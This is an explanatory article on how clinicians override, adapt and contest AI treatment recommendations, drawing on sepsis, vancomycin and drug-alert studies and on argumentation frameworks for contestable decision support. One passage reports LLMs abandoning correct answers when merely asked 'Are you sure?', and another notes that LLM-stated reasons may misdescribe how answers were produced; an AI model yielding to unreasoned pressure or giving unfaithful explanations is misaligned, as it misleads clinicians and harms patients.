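# How clinicians contest and revise AI treatment recommendations

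## What does it mean to contest an AI treatment recommendation?

A clinical decision support system (CDSS) is software that advises clinicians about particular patients. Some systems warn about drug interactions, some propose doses, and some write whole treatment plans. The clinician then accepts, changes or rejects the advice. Contestation is narrower than rejection because it requires a reasoned challenge to a recommendation, addressed to a system or institution that can change it in response. If a clinician only rejects bad advice, this protects the current patient, but the software may well give the same advice for the next one.

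Dosing of vancomycin, an antibiotic for serious infections, shows the difference. Too high a dose can injure the kidneys, while too low a dose can leave the infection untreated and encourage resistance. For *Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* (2023), Liu, Barreto and colleagues interviewed 13 pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota about a dosing model the research team had built. Each pharmacist chose a dose for eight intensive-care cases and then saw the model's dose. One pharmacist insisted on a higher dose because the infection was in a knee joint, and enough of the drug reaches a joint only if the target level is high. Another described patients whose blood pressure suddenly drops. Their kidneys immediately receive less blood, but the damage may not show for a day or two, so a dose based on today's laboratory results can be too high.

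The pharmacist in the knee-joint case can respond in several ways. Ignoring the advice means ordering a dose without weighing the model's figure. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems* (Parsons, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an emergency physician who said that most colleagues ignore a sepsis risk score because it has not helped them decide what to do next. An override is a decision to proceed against the advice, with or without a recorded reason. The Mayo pharmacists' first choice differed from the model's in 88 of 104 case decisions, and in 69 of those 88 they kept their own dose after seeing the model's.

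Clinicians often accept a recommendation only in part. One Mayo pharmacist called this "splitting the difference" with the model. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "advice adaptation" for physicians who start from a weak recommendation and move to a neighbouring combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians often adapted a plan when it was more aggressive than their usual practice, for example when it added a second blood-pressure drug. A clinician can also postpone the decision, as when a Mayo pharmacist would not change a dose until the cultures came back.

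None of these responses has to reach the model. Contestation starts when the pharmacist gives the reason for disagreeing (the infection is in a joint, and this dose is too low for a joint) to software that can take it into account, or to the people who maintain the model. Revision is the change that follows, either to this patient's dose or to the knowledge behind it. A contestation can fail, and it should when the recommendation is sound and the objection is mistaken. If it fails, the pharmacist may still override the recommendation.

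The Mayo pharmacists had little basis for contesting the model's output. Liu and colleagues told them that the model performed very well overall but gave them no details of the features it used. The pharmacist with the knee-joint case therefore could not tell whether the calculation already included that fact.

### What clinicians see, and what an objection can change

A rule-based alert follows conditions that people wrote in advance. If a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy gets an order for amoxicillin, a warning appears. The clinician sees the warning and usually the condition that triggered it. Many alerts are soft stops, which the clinician can dismiss and continue with the order. Frequent alerts lead to alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings without reading them. *SimClinician* (2025), a simulation testbed for mental health diagnosis, treats soft stops and alert fatigue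 as part of the background to how clinicians accept, override or defer advice. A written rule is fairly easy to contest because the clinician can point to the line that is wrong, but dismissing the alert doesn't change the rule, which someone at the hospital or the vendor has to edit.

Models trained on patient records have no such line. They learn associations between past patients' data, treatments and outcomes, and show the clinician a probability, a risk band or a dose. Parsons and colleagues reviewed 21 qualitative studies of these models, excluding systems that work mainly on images or text. Clinicians in many of the studies wanted to know which variables drove the result, and cared most about those they could act on. They also complained that the models lacked free-text notes, bedside observations and facts such as the patient's insurance. Some systems let clinicians compare predicted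 outcomes under different treatments. Clinicians asked for adjustable alert thresholds. Correcting a wrong input can change the output for that patient, but the model's developers would have to change what it has learned.

Interfaces of this kind often let clinicians only accept or reject a recommendation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested an insulin-dosing model on 16 hospital patients and reported that physicians adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. The adoption rate doesn't show why physicians rejected the rest, which a developer would need to know to revise the model.

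An adviser built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to generate answers, gives its recommendation in prose, often with reasons, and the clinician can type an objection in ordinary words. This makes it look more open to challenge than other advisers. *CHORAL* (2026), an LLM-based system for prognosis, displays alternative interpretations of the patient's data, which gave clinicians more concrete grounds for a challenge. But in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) describe plain LLMs as contestable only in a limited sense. An objection may change the answer for the current patient (local contestability), but the mechanism is opaque and the decision logic for later patients stays the same (no global contestability). The reasons on the screen may also misdescribe how the model produced the answer.

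AI models may also change their recommendations when a clinician expresses doubt without giving a reason, though the evidence for this comes from diagnosis. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes an evaluation in which researchers asked ten LLMs "Are you sure?" without adding any clinical information. Overall accuracy fell, and the models changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A new answer after an objection is therefore weak evidence that the objection was good. In the knee-joint case, the recommended dose should change if the pharmacist mentions the joint, but not if the pharmacist only expresses doubt.

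### Why treatment is different from diagnosis

Disputes about treatment are seldom settled as cleanly as disputes about diagnosis, which a later test or the course of the disease can often resolve. One reason is that several treatments may be acceptable. Sivaraman and colleagues gave critical care physicians complex sepsis cases with 14 to 16 possible treatment choices each. Without AI advice, the physicians as a group chose an average of 7.7 different options per case. Sometimes no option is clearly better than another, which clinicians call equipoise. Some participants in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* found it reassuring to see that the options had no significant effect on predicted mortality, and followed their usual practice.

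With so much variation, "wrong advice" usually means advice that experts consider wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, acknowledges that one could argue there is no ground truth in sepsis resuscitation. The researchers designed the "unsafe" recommendations to look inappropriate to most clinicians, and an independent panel of intensive-care specialists validated them. This is reasonable for an experiment, but developers build some of these systems to do better than current practice, so a clinician can't tell whether a recommendation is an error or an improvement just because it is unusual.

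Clinicians can also contest a recommendation on the basis of preferences. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, general practitioners reviewed a model's proposal to replace one class of diabetes drug (GLP-1 receptor agonists) with another (SGLT2 inhibitors). They were sceptical, citing high costs and possible side effects, though some acknowledged that the recommendation was medically sound. A drug can lower blood sugar as predicted and still be a poor choice for someone who cannot afford it or who minds the side effects more than most people do. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* extends contestability to the objective behind a result because, given the same clinical facts, a system prompted from an insurer's perspective may favour different outcomes from one prompted from the patient's.

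Nobody observes the outcome of the rejected option. If the pharmacist orders the higher dose and the patient's kidneys are harmed, no one will find out whether the lower dose would have cured the joint. Researchers can only estimate such outcomes across many patients, which doesn't show who was right about any one of them. Sivaraman and colleagues did this for 6,928 past sepsis patients, using a method that gives more weight to patients whose clinicians happened to act as the model would have advised. The estimate favoured the model overall. In cases where the viable treatments varied widely, it leaned towards the clinicians, but the interval was too wide to be conclusive.

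Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An acceptance rate cannot measure this, because the 90.2% acceptance rate for insulin and the 69 refusals for vancomycin could each reflect good or bad judgement. Researchers need a separate standard for which advice was right. For treatment decisions, that standard is often the judgement of an expert panel, such as the five sepsis experts who scored every option for Sivaraman and colleagues.

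Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. It is narrower than over-reliance, which Parsons and colleagues describe as accepting false predictions. For example, a pharmacist might accept a recommended dose that is too low because nobody has recorded the patient's joint infection. This is over-reliance but not automation bias, because the pharmacist didn't have the evidence that the dose was wrong.

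### Two accounts of what contestation requires

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, ask what an automated decision system must be able to do before anyone can contest it. In their account, a person may object to a model's output, to how the model got from the input to that output, or to the model as a whole. The pharmacist could object that this dose is too low, that the calculation treats a joint like any other site, or that the model underdoses deep infections in general.

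The paper's first requirement is an explanation. A person can object to an output without one, but to object to the reasoning or the whole model, they need to see how the model works. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The person contesting must then give grounds for the objection, either a reason or evidence. The system needs a means of redress, so that a successful objection leads to a correction. Both sides also need a way to interact, in natural language or a structured format, because a one-off explanation doesn't allow follow-up questions. In the paper's running example, a set of rules refuses loans to people with career breaks. An applicant objects that the break was parental leave, and redress means rewriting the rule to allow that exception.

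A footnote in the paper sets aside challenges to the inputs as trivial, since they do not require any change to *M*. That exclusion is hard to maintain in a hospital. If the vancomycin model has a field for the site of infection that was left empty, the pharmacist can fill it in and run the model again. If there is no such field, the model itself has to change to address the objection. Without an explanation, the pharmacist cannot tell which is the case. Bad inputs are also not rare. A clinician in the review by Parsons and colleagues complained of wrongly entered vital signs, such as a temperature of 20. Dejl and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, do let users contest the facts that their system extracts from a case.

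Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, consider diagnosis from the patient's perspective. They interpret the right to contest automated decisions in European data protection law as a right to contest effectively, and argue that a right merely to say "I disagree" is empty. In their view, patients should be able to contest the use of their data, possible bias, the system's performance, and the division of labour between software and professionals. They identify thirteen items of information across these four dimensions. Few patients will want all thirteen, but patients should always be told when AI advice has played a part, because they cannot contest advice they do not know about.

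The two accounts disagree about how much explanation is enough. Ploug and Holm ask for the key inputs behind a decision but require little explanation of the model's inner workings, which lets them claim that contestability does not reduce performance. Leofante and colleagues answer, in effect, that a list of influential inputs cannot always provide grounds for an objection. The vancomycin case supports Leofante and colleagues, because learning that weight and kidney function drove the dose would not tell the pharmacist how the model handles joints. But Ploug and Holm also ask for information that matters a great deal to patients and that the four requirements omit, such as who is responsible. Their list does not require anyone to change the system after a justified complaint, though patients seem to want that too. Focus-group participants in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial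 intelligence in healthcare* wanted to dispute AI recommendations and correct those they believed were wrong.

Ploug and Holm want the patient to see the alternative diagnoses with their probabilities. For a treatment recommendation, the patient would need to see the expected benefits, harms and costs of each alternative, because a patient may sensibly prefer a treatment with a smaller chance of success.

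An ordinary override button lets the clinician dismiss a recommendation and continue, sometimes after picking a reason from a menu. The table compares this button with the thirteen items.

| What the patient may contest | Information the patient needs | What an override button adds |
|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Types of data; their sources | Nothing |
| Bias | Training data; who labelled it; tests for bias | Nothing |
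| Performance | Accuracy; how testers measured it; key inputs; alternatives; what would reopen the decision | At most, a note of the alternative that the clinician chose |
| Division of labour | The software's part; the professionals' part; who is responsible | A record that a clinician departed from the advice |

The button does little better against the four requirements of Leofante and colleagues. It provides no explanation, and its menu captures only some grounds for disagreement, probably not "infection in a joint". The exchange ends with the click, and the software will calculate the next patient's dose as before. The button does secure the clinician's control over this patient's treatment, which is worth having. A loan applicant in the paper's example has no similar control over the loan decision. The button can also become the first step of a contestation if the clinician can write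 a reason in free text, someone with authority over the model reads it, and that person can change the model or explain why not.

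## Why do clinicians reject or alter treatment recommendations?

Most of the evidence on rejected computer advice comes from drug alerts, because prescribing software has logged overrides since at least 2000. Hospitals hold millions of override records, many of which include a reason the clinician chose from a menu.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts, and how often with good reason

In *A survey of factors affecting clinician acceptance of clinical decision support*, Sittig, Krall and colleagues (2006) cited earlier reports in which clinicians overrode or ignored 54 to 91% of computer suggestions. They added that nearly all of those alerts were true positives, so most observers would consider ignoring them poor practice. Their own survey went to 225 primary care physicians at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, a health plan in Oregon and Washington, and 110 replied. Four in five said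 they were less likely to accept an alert when they were behind schedule, and 84% ran at least 20 minutes late some of the time or more often. But physicians who were often late reported accepting about as many alerts as their colleagues, so the effect of time pressure is less certain than the four-in-five figure suggests.

Later studies found a wider range of override rates. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46.2 to 96.2%. A more recent review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, gives 49 to 96% for drug-interaction alerts. That range comes from earlier work, so it is weak evidence about what clinicians do now.

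Recent hospital data suggest that how often clinicians reject alerts depends heavily on the kind of alert and on who receives it. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.91% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts from 2020 to 2024 about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of common painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts overall, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology.

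Logs can also overstate both acceptance and rejection. Some physicians change an order after an alert and then prescribe the original again, which a simple log counts as acceptance. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* raises the possibility that a log records a rejection even though the alert worked, because a physician may override an interaction alert but later stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing to check for harm.

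To find out whether clinicians had good grounds for overriding alerts, researchers compared samples of overrides with guidelines and patients' records. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of overrides appropriate. The figure was at least 63.4% for drug-allergy alerts but ranged from 0 to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed, so the variation probably comes from differences between studies in which alerts hospitals had switched on and what reviewers accepted as a good reason.

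The lowest share of overrides judged appropriate, 29.4%, comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts, and reviewers judged 85 of 289 sampled overrides appropriate, typically because the patient's kidney function had fallen below the threshold only temporarily. Forty of the 584 prescribers received almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if the forty were treating sicker patients who had fewer alternatives.

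### What the recorded reasons leave out

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared the reasons clinicians gave for overriding drug interaction alerts with what they did next. The study covered 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals, where a committee had already removed many unhelpful alerts. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of the 496 appropriate. The figures may not hold for clinicians who override alerts less often.

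The most common reason for overriding an alert, at 43.9%, was "will monitor as recommended", which doesn't identify any fault in the alert. Among 121 overrides that gave this reason and that the researchers had judged appropriate, only 43 had the monitoring documented in the patient's records. "Patient has already tolerated combination", a claim about the patient, was better supported. In 63 of 78 cases, enough time had passed for the newer drug to reach a steady level in the body.

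Clinicians seldom used the free-text box, where they could have stated a specific objection. They chose "other" for 98 overrides and typed an explanation for 18. For the remaining 80, they typed no reason into the alert, but the researchers found a possible one in the notes for 70.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals, most of which were recorded without a useful reason. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which gives almost no information about why they overrode the alert. They typed free text for fewer than one override in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

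Menus can also mix disagreement with delay. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert that recommends treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 59.6% of the time. They most often chose to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. A clinician who does any of these may still follow the advice later. Clinicians were more specific in the free-text comments. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, while others disagreed with the recommendation or thought that another doctor should deal with it.

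A few of the reasons clinicians record identify problems that a system could correct. One is that the patient has tolerated the drug before. In the study of painkiller alerts, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and 4% for everyone else. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* uses records of tolerance to find false allergy alerts. Another reason is an out-of-date medication list. In four of the 18 written explanations that Slight and colleagues collected, clinicians pointed out that the patient no longer took one of the two drugs, and physicians at Kaiser made the same complaint.

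Sometimes an alert appears at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that fires when a physician opens the review of a patient's home medications before the pharmacist has finished their part. Rewriting the trigger would fix the problem for everyone. Kaiser's leaders did something similar after the 2006 survey and other work going on at the time. They switched off all preventive care reminders, re-examined the logic, and brought back revised versions several weeks later. This global revision came from surveys and reviews rather than from clinicians overriding alerts.

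### Accepting part of a recommendation

A treatment plan gives a clinician more to disagree with than an alert does. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat patients with sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis often lowers blood pressure, which clinicians raise with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), or both. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm.

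The recommendations came from a version of the AI Clinician, a well-known model from other researchers, that Sivaraman and colleagues retrained on the records of 18,143 patients. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions with the best long-run result. The model sorts patients into 750 states according to their vital signs, laboratory results and other data. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 actions (five levels of fluid combined with five levels of vasopressor) is associated with the best survival in past records. Each recommendation covers four hours.

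The participants included 15 attending physicians (the most senior clinicians on the unit), six advanced practice providers and three fellows (physicians in specialist training). Each decided four cases, choosing for both fluids and vasopressors whether to start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. The researchers picked moments when the model's advice differed from what clinicians had most often done for similar patients. In one case, a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator had low blood pressure. The model recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluids, but most attending physicians who decided without AI chose the reverse.

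Participants decided the first case without AI. In the second, they saw the AI's recommendation as plain text. In the third, they also saw a chart of the five variables that had contributed most to the model's classification of the patient. In the fourth, the text came with a chart showing the model's score for each of five possible treatments and how often past clinicians had used each one. Everyone saw these formats in the same order, so practice may explain some of the differences between formats.

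Explanations improved clinicians' opinion of the AI more than they changed treatment choices. On seven-point scales, participants rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful, and its effect on their confidence 1.08 points more positive, with the chart of variables than with text alone. But they chose the model's combination about 42% of the time in every format, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen it. Participants also found cases harder when they saw the ranked treatments than when they had no AI.

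Individual participants varied widely around these averages. The researchers sorted them into four groups by how they used the recommendation across their three AI-assisted cases. The paper calls the last group "Rely" in its introduction and "Trust" in its results.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It did not change any of their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They weighed its parts separately, and could follow one and reject or delay another |
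| Consider | 3 | They either followed it fully or decided on their own |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Clinicians in the Ignore group sometimes considered the advice. One objected to a vasopressor because the patient's high blood sugar was probably making her lose fluid in her urine. Another gave fluids as planned but said the recommendation had made them think harder about vasopressors. The three in the Consider group mostly deferred to the model when they were unsure. The two in the Trust group, both attending physicians, tended to stress that the model used objective data. Seniority did not seem to predict which group a clinician was in, though with groups this small a real link would be easy to miss.

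The 12 clinicians in the Negotiate group made three AI-assisted decisions each, or 36 of the study's 72. The recommendation had no influence on 18 of these 36 decisions. In 14, the clinician agreed with the recommendation about fluids or vasopressors, but not both. Clinicians discussed the dosage in 12, most often to reject it. These counts overlap because one decision can involve several parts of the plan.

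Across all participants, 36 AI-assisted decisions differed from the choice most attending physicians had made without AI. Only six of these matched the model's recommendation exactly. The AI may have led some clinicians to depart from the usual treatment without adopting the one it recommended, but the study was too small to establish this.

One clinician in the Negotiate group started to follow a recommendation for vasopressors, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and added some. Another liked having a specific dose when they already agreed with the overall plan, because it was one less decision to make. A third had no real objection to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Clinicians were more willing to accept an unexpected recommendation when the patient seemed fairly stable, and one who would otherwise have tried fluids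 accepted vasopressors because the choice was "a coin toss anyway".

An ordinary log would not capture most of this detail. The study's answer form recorded only the direction of each treatment, so the researchers learned of objections to dose and timing only because participants said them aloud. A log would show the clinician who postponed the vasopressor as having rejected it. The 12-7-3-2 split may not hold at other hospitals, since it comes from three decisions per person in cases chosen for disagreement.

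### Confirmation and acceptance

A log can also mislead when the clinician agrees. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, separates the pieces of information on the screen and traces how each affects a clinician's reasoning. The model behind it finds the 100 past patients most like the current one. The researchers used them to build eight cues:

- the features that the patient shares with these similar patients;
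- the features that are unusual for them;
- the risk of an outcome, such as death;
- whether that risk differs with the treatment plan;
- how often clinicians chose a given plan;
- whether most clinicians chose the same plan;
- the mention of a possible plan;
- a plan presented as the best.

The researchers combined the cues into seven interfaces, from a plain recommendation to a display that let clinicians select a plan and see the predicted risk. They first joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds. Then 25 fellows each worked through four complex sepsis cases, three with different interfaces and one without AI. Only five or six fellows saw any one interface for a given case, enough to notice ways of reasoning but too few to measure how common they are.

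*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* uses "confirmation" for cases where a fellow already had an assessment or plan and became more confident because the AI agreed, and "acceptance" for cases where a fellow had no plan yet and adopted the AI's. Both would appear in a log as accepted advice. Even acceptance may have little effect on the decision. All six fellows who saw a recommendation to withdraw one patient's second vasopressor accepted it, but most fellows who saw other interfaces, or none, had reached a similar view. Fellows rarely accepted advice that contradicted their first assessment, and did so only after something surprising on the screen had led them to think through the case again.

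Merely mentioning an option could have more effect than a recommendation. Of the 19 fellows whose screens mentioned diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) for one patient, 12 considered giving them and nine did. Of the six fellows who assessed the same patient without AI, one considered them. Learning that few clinicians had chosen a plan could also lead a fellow to abandon it, as the researchers saw in four cases.

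Some rejections helped clinicians reason about the patient. One fellow disagreed with advice to withhold both fluids and vasopressors and looked for reasons the patient needed the drugs. This led the fellow to suspect hepatorenal syndrome, a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease, in which case the patient would need a higher blood pressure. The disagreement also produced a specific objection that a system could test against the patient's record.

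### When the advice itself is poor

Clinicians sometimes reject a recommendation because it is bad. In *An AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Antibiotic Therapy in Sepsis (KINBIOTICS)*, Düvel, Lampe and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 intensive-care physicians at three German clinical centres about a pilot system that recommends antibiotics. They also held three focus groups. The researchers knew the model was not yet accurate and warned the physicians that its advice was probably unreliable. Each physician reviewed the same five patients at two points, on admission to intensive care and after the laboratory had reported on the bacteria, usually two to three days into treatment.

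Agreement with the first choice of antibiotic ranged from 3 of 19 physicians in one case to 15 of 18 in another. In one case, 11 physicians agreed with the first recommendation and 7 rejected it, but 18 of 19 rejected the later recommendation. These counts do not fit the paper's remark that most respondents agreed with the system in each case.

The system often recommended piperacillin/tazobactam, a combination that works against many kinds of bacteria, because it was by far the most common treatment in the training data. Overuse of such broad-spectrum drugs encourages resistance, which the project was meant to reduce. One physician would not start with such a broad drug when the patient's procalcitonin, a blood marker that rises in bacterial infections, was normal. Another called it an "absolute no-go" for *Staphylococcus aureus* in the bloodstream, but conceded that the recommendation reflected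 what doctors actually do.

When the procalcitonin field was empty, physicians found it hard to judge the recommendation. Younger physicians were more inclined to agree with recommendations, while more experienced ones were more confident in accepting or rejecting them. Participants also expected to have to document and justify any departure from the advice, and this extra work could lead a busy physician to accept a recommendation they would otherwise have changed.

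The review by Parsons and colleagues found similar reasons. Clinicians disregarded a system's output when it was far from their own assessment, seemed illogical, departed from standard practice or missed important context. The review is only partly independent evidence because it includes the 2023 sepsis study and the vancomycin interviews. It also found that, after disagreeing with a recommendation, some clinicians consulted colleagues, ordered tests, examined the patient or went back to the records, and based their decision on what they found. In a log this looks like an ordinary override, even though the recommendation led to a more careful decision.

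### Which reasons could a system act on?

The table groups the reasons by what a system or its maintainers would need to do in response. A clinician may have several reasons at once. The table does not show whether the clinician is right. Determining that requires separate evidence from experiments.

| Reason | Example | Where it comes from | Could a system act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing patient facts | The model does not take the suspected site of infection into account | Düvel and colleagues | Yes, if someone can enter the fact and the model can use it |
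| Implausible dose | 75 mL of fluid over four hours is far less than clinicians usually give | Sivaraman and colleagues | Yes, by correcting the available doses for all patients |
| Conflict with a guideline | The model recommends vasopressors before the patient has had fluids | Sivaraman and colleagues | Partly, by showing the evidence for the departure or withdrawing the advice |
| Unexplained reasoning | A clinician cannot see why a low blood urea result favours fluids over vasopressors | Sivaraman and colleagues | Partly, with a better explanation, though the advice may stay the same |
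| Patient preference | A clinician wants to discuss a blood pressure drug with the patient first | *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* | Yes, if the patient's answer can change how the system ranks the options |
| Alert burden | A physician who is running late dismisses a warning | Sittig and colleagues | Not for this patient, but the hospital can remove, reword or move the alert |
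| Usual practice | A clinician who gives little fluid finds the advice too "fluid aggressive" | Sivaraman and colleagues | Only if the clinician can give the reason behind the habit |

Missing information seems easiest to address when it is already in the patient's record, as an old laboratory result may be, because software could retrieve it. But 11 of the 24 clinicians in the 2023 sepsis study wanted information that had not been recorded yet, such as an ultrasound scan or a test in which they raise the patient's legs to see whether extra fluid would help. A system could prompt clinicians to do such a test before it recommends an amount of fluid, though the AI Clinician would need retraining to use the result.

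The disputed 75 mL dose resulted from a design decision. The developers had divided past doses into groups of roughly equal size, and since most four-hour periods involved little fluid, all the resulting levels were low. One clinician compared the recommended amount to "sprinkling water on her". Addressing the objection requires no further information about this patient. The developers need to choose different dose levels, which would benefit every later patient.

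Conflicts with guidelines are harder to settle. Eight clinicians in the sepsis study expected the AI to follow the standard approach of giving about 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight and adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. But the guideline allows exceptions, and some evidence favours starting vasopressors earlier. Forcing the model to comply would prevent it from improving on the guideline. The German physicians had a better case for building guidelines into the antibiotic system, because its broad-spectrum recommendations came from copying common prescriptions. In both situations, clinicians can reasonably ask what evidence supports departing from the guideline, and the system should not keep recommending a departure if there is none.

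Even when a system explains a recommendation, the explanation may not resolve a clinician's doubts. The chart of variables in the sepsis study showed why the model had placed the patient in a particular state, but not why patients in that state should receive fluids or vasopressors, which was what the clinician who asked about blood urea wanted to know. Several participants would trust the system only after credible research, preferably a randomised trial, had shown that it helped patients. An explanation of a single recommendation cannot provide that evidence.

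Evidence on patient preference is limited, partly because of study design. Participants in the think-aloud sessions had laboratory values and a short description but no patient to talk to, so preferences had little chance to come up. For the blood pressure alert, by contrast, clinicians chose "will discuss with patient" after 14.4% of all alerts. These discussions help the system only if it receives their results in a form it can use.

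Alert burden needs to be handled differently from the other reasons, because it doesn't show whether a recommendation suits the patient. Clinicians disregarded the reminders in the prescription review system 99% of the time. Some of those reminders were probably wrong, but clinicians may have dismissed others without reading them, so developers can't treat every override as a medical objection. A hospital would have to review a sample of these cases before changing the reminders' medical content.

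## How can a recommendation be represented as arguments that a clinician can attack?

Computational argumentation lets clinicians see and dispute the reasons behind a recommendation. In this group of formal methods, software stores the reasons for and against a recommendation as separate arguments, records which arguments conflict, and computes which prevail. A clinician who disagrees can add an argument, and the software recalculates the result.

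### How one argument defeats or restores another

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the framework that much of this research builds on. The framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. An attack is a reason to reject the argument it targets. The framework is abstract because whether an argument is accepted depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on what the arguments are about.

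Suppose a 34-year-old woman has high blood pressure, and the software holds three arguments about an ACE inhibitor, a common drug for the condition:

- Treatment: she should take an ACE inhibitor because it lowers blood pressure.
- Contraindication: she should not take it because she is breastfeeding.
- Update: she stopped breastfeeding two months ago, and her record is out of date.

Without the update, nothing attacks the contraindication, so it defeats the treatment argument. When the clinician adds the update, nothing attacks it, so it defeats the contraindication. The treatment argument then has no undefeated attacker and stands again, which researchers call reinstatement. The update removes the reason against an ACE inhibitor but gives no reason to prefer one.

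A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if its members attack every attacker of that argument. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The empty set is always admissible. Here, the update is admissible both alone and together with the treatment argument. The treatment argument alone is not admissible, because it does not attack the contraindication. Sassoon, Kökciyan and colleagues (2021) work through the same pattern in *Argumentation schemes for clinical decision support* and reach the same result.

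Software still needs a rule for choosing among admissible sets. The grounded extension is the cautious choice. It starts with every argument that nothing attacks, adds whatever those arguments defend, and repeats this until there is nothing more to add. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. In the breastfeeding example, both contain the treatment argument and the update.

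Grounded and preferred extensions differ when two arguments attack each other. An ACE inhibitor and an angiotensin II receptor blocker (ARB) are alternatives for many younger patients, who should not take both, so the argument for each drug attacks the argument for the other. The grounded extension is then empty, but there are two preferred extensions, one for each drug. Sassoon and colleagues use preferred extensions and leave the choice to the general practitioner (GP) and the patient. This fits treatment decisions well, since several options are often acceptable.

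Neither rule checks whether an argument is true, so a mistaken objection succeeds unless someone answers it. For example, if the woman is in fact still breastfeeding, the update reinstates the drug anyway unless someone adds an argument against the update.

### Where a clinician can object

Dung's framework needs arguments as input. Argumentation schemes, which the philosopher Douglas Walton developed, are templates for common patterns of reasoning. Each usually comes with critical questions about how that reasoning can fail. For an argument from expert opinion, one such question is whether the person is an expert.

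Sassoon and colleagues adapted these schemes to treatment decisions with the help of a GP. They started from a general scheme for deciding what to do, which has 16 critical questions, and reduced it to a treatment scheme with four. Under this scheme, a clinician should consider a treatment if, given the facts about the patient, it promotes a goal such as lower blood pressure. Each critical question gives the clinician a way to object, and most of the resulting objections can themselves be challenged.

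| Critical question | Example of an objection | How someone could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the treatment failed in this patient before? | A similar drug did not lower her blood pressure | The two drugs differ in an important way |
| Has it caused side effects in this patient? | She has had headaches since she started it | Something else explains the headaches, or the clinician can relieve them |
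| Do the patient's facts rule it out? | She is breastfeeding | The scheme provides no questions for this objection |
| Is there another way to reach the same goal? | A different drug would also lower her blood pressure | The same four questions apply to the other drug |

In one of the paper's case studies, the recommendation depends on a clinician's judgement. Rachel is 60 and has had a stroke and high blood pressure. The guideline from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends a calcium-channel blocker for patients over 55, so her GP prescribes one. She returns a few days later with a headache. If the GP judges that the drug caused it, a side-effect argument defeats the argument for the drug, and the software recommends a thiazide-like diuretic. If the GP judges that the drug did not cause it, that judgement becomes an argument against the side-effect argument,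 and the software recommends the original drug again.

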